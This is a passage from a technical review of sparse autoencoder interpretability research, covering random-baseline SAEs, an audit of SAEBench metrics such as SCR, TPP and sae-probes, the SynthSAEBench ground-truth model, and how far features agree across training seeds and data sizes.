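of the activation's squared length. Real activations are not spread evenly over all directions, so the close agreement with 0.43 may be partly luck. Still, it fits Korznikov and colleagues' hypothesis that the encoder mainly selects useful combinations from a large random dictionary.

The 0.57 to 0.58 that they highlight for the frozen decoder comes from a less random version. They used 100,000 tokens of text to estimate how Gemma-2-2B's activations vary, then drew the decoder's directions from a distribution with the same pattern of variation. This dictionary contains information about the model's activations, although it has no learned features.

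Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores depend on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Freezing a random encoder is therefore a better test of these scores than freezing a random decoder, which affects firing only indirectly, because the encoder has to learn to work with random directions. With JumpReLU, the frozen encoder SAE scored 0.635 on sparse probing, compared with 0.704 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Its random latents achieved about two thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

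Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to dictionary size. Among tens of thousands of random latents, some will match a concept fairly well by chance, and the probe uses labeled examples to pick the best one. Part of the score therefore comes from this search and not from the SAE's training.

The RAVEL score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves others. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.50, because it never changes the intended fact but preserves almost all the others. On layer 12, the frozen decoder SAE's 0.55 is therefore close to no useful editing, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is well above it. On layer 19, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the fully frozen ones about 0.49. These scores are close because none of the SAEs edited facts well there, so they provide little evidence about random features.

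The baselines also matched the trained SAEs less closely on probing at layer 19. The trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.813 with one latent, and the best baseline scored 0.736.

One defense of SAEs is that groups of latents may represent concepts even if individual latents don't. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label individual latents and steer with them, so a dictionary whose latents worked only in groups would be of little use for that. They also point out that the best baselines were only 3% to 8% behind the trained SAEs on probing with five latents. But five latents are a limited test of groups, and on layer 12 the trained SAEs led the best baseline by more with five latents than with one.

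Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, with the same data and several seeds, and examining the gap on each metric separately. On layer 12, the probing gap is so small that researchers can infer little about an SAE's training from a good score. The gap in explained variance is large and consistent, so researchers can use that metric to detect training. But the artificial test showed that they still can't use it to tell whether the SAE has found the right features.

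## An audit of the benchmarks meant to replace reconstruction and sparsity

SAEBench's task scores are proxy metrics too. A higher score for sparse probing or spurious correlation removal (SCR) is supposed to mean that an SAE has found more of a language model's real features, but researchers can't check this without knowing the model's real features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested six of the scores and advised researchers to stop using two, SCR and targeted probe perturbation (TPP).

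### Five requirements and three tests

Chanin requires five things of a metric:

- It should rise with the true quality of the SAE wherever that quality is known.
- It should rise as the SAE trains.
- It should give nearly the same result when a researcher scores the same SAE again with a different random seed.
- It should separate different SAEs by much more than it fluctuates between nearby points in training.
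- It should rank SAEs the same way when the researcher changes a setting that ought not to matter, such as how many latents to use.

No single group of SAEs can test all five, so the audit uses three tests. One scores the same SAE repeatedly, another follows SAEs through training, and the third uses artificial activations with known features.

The six metrics are sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and sae-probes, which is a newer version of sparse probing. SAEBench's original version of sparse probing uses five datasets, while sae-probes uses the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. The newer version also tunes each probe by cross-validation, which means testing several settings on held-out parts of the training data.

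### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin ran each metric with five random seeds on a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents. The SAE never changed, so any variation in its scores is noise. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For SCR and TPP, "top-50" means the metric sets 50 latents to zero.

| Metric | Standard deviation | Mean | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
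|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.001 | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.009 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.008 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, top-500 | 0.022 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, top-50 | 0.021 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The coefficient for TPP reaches 39% at top-10, where the mean score is only 0.025. These percentages exaggerate the contrast with SCR, because dividing by a mean near zero makes any noise look large. TPP at top-50 and SCR at top-500 have almost the same standard deviation.

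RAVEL's overall score varies less than the two scores it averages. The score for changing the intended fact and the score for preserving other facts each have a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their average has one of only 0.001. A run that overstates one score must therefore understate the other.

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the gap is unlikely to be noise. If one score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two independent scores has one of $s\sqrt{2}$. For a 95% test with $s$ estimated from five runs, the multiplier is 2.78, which gives

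$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

Suppose two SAEs score 0.75 and 0.77 on sparse probing with one latent. The standard deviation is 0.009, so the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.009, or about 0.035. The gap of 0.02 is therefore too small to show reliably which SAE is better on this benchmark. On sae-probes, the same gap would be five times the smallest reliable difference.

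Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with a frozen decoder scored within 0.01 of the fully trained one on sparse probing with one latent. They averaged three seeds, which lowers the threshold, but it is still above 0.01. This metric therefore can't be used to tell whether training the decoder helped slightly or not at all.

The thresholds are rough. With only five runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and the estimates differed by up to a factor of about two among the four SAEs that Chanin rescored. A gap above the threshold shows only that the two SAEs being compared differ. Training is also random, so a researcher needs several SAEs of each design to conclude that one design is better.

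### Two scores that fall during training

Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each, with 50 or 100 latents active at a time, and saved 28 checkpoints per SAE to track scores through training. Most scores rose steadily.

TPP rose during training when the metric zeroed ten latents or fewer, but fell for all four SAEs when it zeroed 50 or more. SCR also fell for all four at 50 or more, and for both BatchTopK SAEs even at ten, which Chanin treats as the standard setting. The steeper of those two declines was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens after warm-up. That is three times the smallest reliable difference, so scoring noise doesn't explain it, and a researcher who relied on this score would stop training early.

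Requiring scores to rise during training makes sense only if training keeps improving an SAE's features. But the sparsity penalty rewards feature absorption, so longer training could make some features worse, and a metric that detected this should fall. The decline in SCR and TPP is a good reason to suspect them, but only a comparison with known features can show that they are invalid.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

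The four SAEs differ greatly, so a useful metric should separate them easily. Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by how much the scores fluctuated around their smoothed training curves. This ratio was 14.2 for squared error and explained variance, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

Researchers more often need to choose between variants of one design. For this case, Chanin trained four kinds of Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many smaller sets of latents, from one to four, had to reconstruct the activation at each training step. Each kind had three SAEs with different training seeds. The variation in a metric then has three sources, and the share that comes from the kind of SAE is

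$$\frac{V_{\text{kind}}}{V_{\text{kind}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}.$$

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics exceeded 0.20. Four belong to what Chanin calls the core reconstruction metrics: squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, and the proportion of latents that ever fire. The first three measure almost the same thing, and the fourth isn't strictly a measure of reconstruction. The other three metrics are the overall RAVEL score, sae-probes with one latent, and sae-probes with five latents.

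A metric that passes can still be a poor guide to small differences. The share for sae-probes was 0.27 with one latent and 0.25 with five, but 0.15 with two, for no obvious reason. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the kind of SAE accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%, so if someone trained one SAE of each kind, the differences in their scores would mostly come from the seeds.

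On nine metrics, including SCR and TPP at top-10, a different candidate won for each of the three seeds. Four equally good candidates would produce three different winners 38% of the time, so the variance shares are better evidence.

The metrics also ranked the SAEs differently. For the four very different SAEs, the average rank correlation between two metrics was 0.44. For the four kinds of Matryoshka SAE it was 0.08, so one metric's ranking was almost useless for predicting another's. The correlation between sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten was even negative, at −0.4. A correlation over four items is crude, and −0.4 is not unusual by chance, but a researcher with these results would have no basis for choosing the best SAE.

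### An artificial model with 16,384 features

A metric could pass all of these tests and still measure the wrong thing. To compare scores with true quality, Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k, an artificial source of activations built by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and generates each activation as follows:

1. Draw a random number for each feature from a normal distribution, with weak correlations between features. The feature fires if the number exceeds a threshold, which is 0.25 for the most common feature (present in 40% of inputs) and 3.29 for the rarest (1 in 2,000).
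2. Silence every child feature whose parent isn't firing, and let at most one child of each parent fire.
3. Give each remaining feature a strength, typically around 4 or 5. A child's strength also depends on its parent's.
4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength, and add up the results and a fixed bias.

The parent and child features form 128 trees with 10,880 features in total, and the other 5,504 features belong to no tree. On average, 34 features are active at once.

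This benchmark addresses some objections to Korznikov and colleagues' test, which used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Its features are correlated and hierarchical, and its space is less crowded, with one active feature for every 23 dimensions instead of every five. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound. SAEs assume that activations are sums of fixed directions, so a design that fails when this is exactly true is unlikely to work on a language model.

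They score an SAE against the known features in two ways. GT-MCC, the ground-truth mean correlation coefficient, concerns the decoder. It pairs decoder directions $w_j$ with true features $d_i$, using each at most once, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then averages over the pairs:

$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|,$$

where $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features and all directions have length 1. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and random directions would score about 0.15 here.

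GT-F1 concerns the encoder. It matches each latent with a feature and tests whether the two are active on the same inputs. Suppose a latent fires on 100 inputs, 80 of which contain its feature, and the feature is present in 160 inputs overall. Precision is 80/100 = 0.8 and recall is 80/160 = 0.5. F1 is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62,$$

and GT-F1 averages this over the latents.

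GT-F1 and GT-MCC can rank SAEs differently. With a higher L0, latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but fire more often when the features are absent. Only GT-F1 penalizes these false positives, so it mostly falls as L0 rises, while GT-MCC rises slightly or stays level.

### Which scores follow feature recovery

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Each had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are probably also too small to represent every feature. Chanin assumes that an SAE this small should learn the 4,096 most common features.

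Four more SAEs served as controls. Two had random weights, one adjusted to an L0 of about 25. The third was a trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The fourth was an oracle whose decoder contained the 4,096 most common features and whose latents fired exactly when those features were present. It scored 1 on both ground-truth measures.

The tasks imitate SAEBench. For sparse probing, a probe must detect whether a given feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", is firing. For TPP, zeroing the latents for one child should affect that child's probe but not its siblings' probes. For SCR, a probe learns from examples in which two features always occur together, and zeroing the latents for one should make the probe rely on the other. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real text, so this test can't cover them.

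The table shows the rank correlation between each score and GT-MCC over the 35 trained SAEs. The settings are 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR.

| Score | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
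| TPP, features too rare for the SAEs to learn | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well. TPP at top-10 is unrelated to GT-MCC, and its correlation with GT-F1 is −0.69. TPP also predicts GT-MCC better when the task uses features that the SAEs shouldn't have learned, even though the two should then be unrelated.

SAEs with better dictionaries tend to score higher on SCR at top-10 but lower at top-500. Even at top-10, the perfect oracle scores below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because it has a single latent for the unwanted feature, so zeroing ten latents also removes nine others that may carry useful information. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over several latents would lose less of that information.

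Changes to the artificial model also affected SCR's correlation with GT-MCC. At top-10, the correlation was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. Each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, so the exact values mean little, but a researcher can't know which version of the artificial model resembles a language model.

These results don't discredit everything researchers have concluded from SCR. Karvonen and colleagues usually zeroed 20 latents, and the correlation was still positive at that setting. They also found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on several tasks despite mediocre reconstruction, and these SAEs have the best GT-MCC and GT-F1 on the artificial data too.

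The correlations also have a weakness, because they combine SAEs with different L0 values. GT-MCC tends to rise with L0, so a score that only tracked L0 would have some positive correlation with it. Sparse probing may have done well partly for this reason. With 16 latents and single features, its correlation with GT-F1, which usually falls as L0 rises, is −0.22. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either GT-MCC or GT-F1, which is a lenient standard.

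### Reconstruction error as a consistent but misleading score

Reconstruction error does better than any task score on the requirements that don't involve known features. It improves smoothly during training, separates different SAEs most clearly and ranked the four kinds of Matryoshka SAE in the same order for every seed. But the SAE with the lowest error may not be the best one. Error was always lowest for the kind with only one extra set of latents to reconstruct, while the kind with two always scored highest on sae-probes with five latents. Both results held for every seed, so consistency across seeds can't show which metric is right.

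Known features provide a clearer case. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs and found that Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but poor GT-MCC and GT-F1. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one after another. At each step it takes the latent $w$ most similar to what remains of the activation, $r_t$, and subtracts that latent's contribution:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (w \cdot r_t)\,w.$$

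In a crowded space, some latent will usually overlap with the remainder even if its feature is absent, and choosing that latent still lowers the error.

To test this explanation, they fixed the number of features and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, the other designs explained less of the variance, as expected for a harder problem. Matching Pursuit explained more even though its GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell, so ranking these SAEs by reconstruction would have given a clear and repeatable but wrong answer.

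### Why sae-probes does best

Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the task scores and attributes this to its many datasets and cross-validated probes. If the noise were independent across datasets, averaging over 113 datasets instead of five would shrink it by a factor of almost five. The measured standard deviation fell from 0.009 to 0.001 with one latent, but only from 0.003 to 0.002 with five latents.

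The evidence that probing tracks feature recovery comes from the artificial version of ordinary sparse probing, so it supports sae-probes only indirectly. In that test, probes using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, although GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe that combines 16 latents can score well even when the latents are mediocre, so the score can't separate good SAEs from better ones. Scores for language models are further from the maximum, at about 0.80 for sae-probes with five latents.

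Chanin found a more basic gap by shuffling the decoder of a published Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 16,000 latents. Every latent still fired on the same inputs but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The last row is for a random SAE with about the same L0.

| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Automated interpretability | TPP | SCR | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
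| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

A useless decoder gets full marks on the three metrics on the left, so they don't show whether its directions are suitable for steering. SCR and TPP do detect the damage, which is a reason to keep the idea behind them even if the present versions are unreliable. Of the metrics that Chanin still recommends, only RAVEL and the reconstruction scores depend on the decoder. The shuffling wouldn't change the GT-MCC score either, because that score doesn't depend on which latent each direction belongs to.

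### Limits of the audit

Most of the evidence comes from one language model. The repeated scoring covered SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but both training experiments used only Gemma-2-2B. The four very different SAEs had one training seed each. The Matryoshka SAEs had three, which Chanin calls the minimum for separating the sources of variation. They were trained on 300 million tokens, which may have been too few for the scores to settle.

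As with the earlier artificial tests, the features in SynthSAEBench may differ from those in a real language model, so a metric could work on one and fail on the other. Chanin helped create both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, so the audit's ground truth doesn't come from an independent source.

### Similar scores from different features

Two SAEs with equal scores need not contain the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to initialize their weights. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the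 model uses.

The other 70% aren't necessarily wrong. If a model has far more features than an SAE has latents, each SAE could find a different selection of real features. But researchers can't assume that a latent they find in one SAE will appear in another.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared features and scores directly. They trained four SAE designs on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million. To compare features, they paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one by similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

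| Design | Training tokens | Same partner in both pairings | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The scores were much closer. On average, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored 0.002 lower on loss recovered and 0.006 higher on sparse probing with one latent. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with four pairs of SAEs the test could easily miss a real difference. An SAE can score about the same as another on standard metrics while sharing less than a third of its features.

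Having the same partner in both pairings is weak evidence of a shared feature. In one poorly aligned pair, the latent from the smaller training run responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting and code. In a well-aligned pair, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs. The percentage of latents counted as shared also depends heavily on the cutoff. For BatchTopK SAEs trained with 50 million tokens on the language model Qwen3-8B, it was 18% at a cutoff of 0.7 and 49% at 0.5.

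Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features as the data grow. The proof assumes that training finds the best dictionary and that there is only one, but SAEs often fail to meet either condition. They cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues that suggests how SAEs with different features can get similar scores. The features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they lie in subspaces that stay much the same across seeds, so two SAEs can span the same plane with different pairs of directions.

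It is harder to say how much of the mismatch comes from having less data. The natural baseline is two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens each with different seeds, and given Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure, these might not share most of their features either. The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compared may also have had the same starting weights, which would make their features match better than they would across seeds. Two of the three example pairs have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely with independent starts.

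It is also unclear how long each SAE was trained. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimization steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once. If each activation was used only once, in batches of 2,048, then 5 million activations would last about 2,400 steps and 500 million about 244,000, so the SAEs with less data may also have been trained for far fewer steps.

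Many of their task scores rose and fell irregularly as the amount of data increased. For one BatchTopK SAE, the score for sparse probing with one latent rose from 0.732 to 0.787, fell to 0.729 and then rose to 0.765. Such changes may have little to do with the amount of data, since this score depended strongly on the training seed in Chanin's experiment.

Absorption in ReLU SAEs more clearly worsened with training. On a scale where higher means less absorption, the SAEs trained on 500 million tokens scored 0.098 lower than those trained on 5 million, and the difference was highly significant. This supports the doubt about whether every score should have to rise during training. It also means that better agreement between SAEs wouldn't prove their features correct, because SAEs that all absorb "starts with S" into the latent for "short" would agree on the same mistake.
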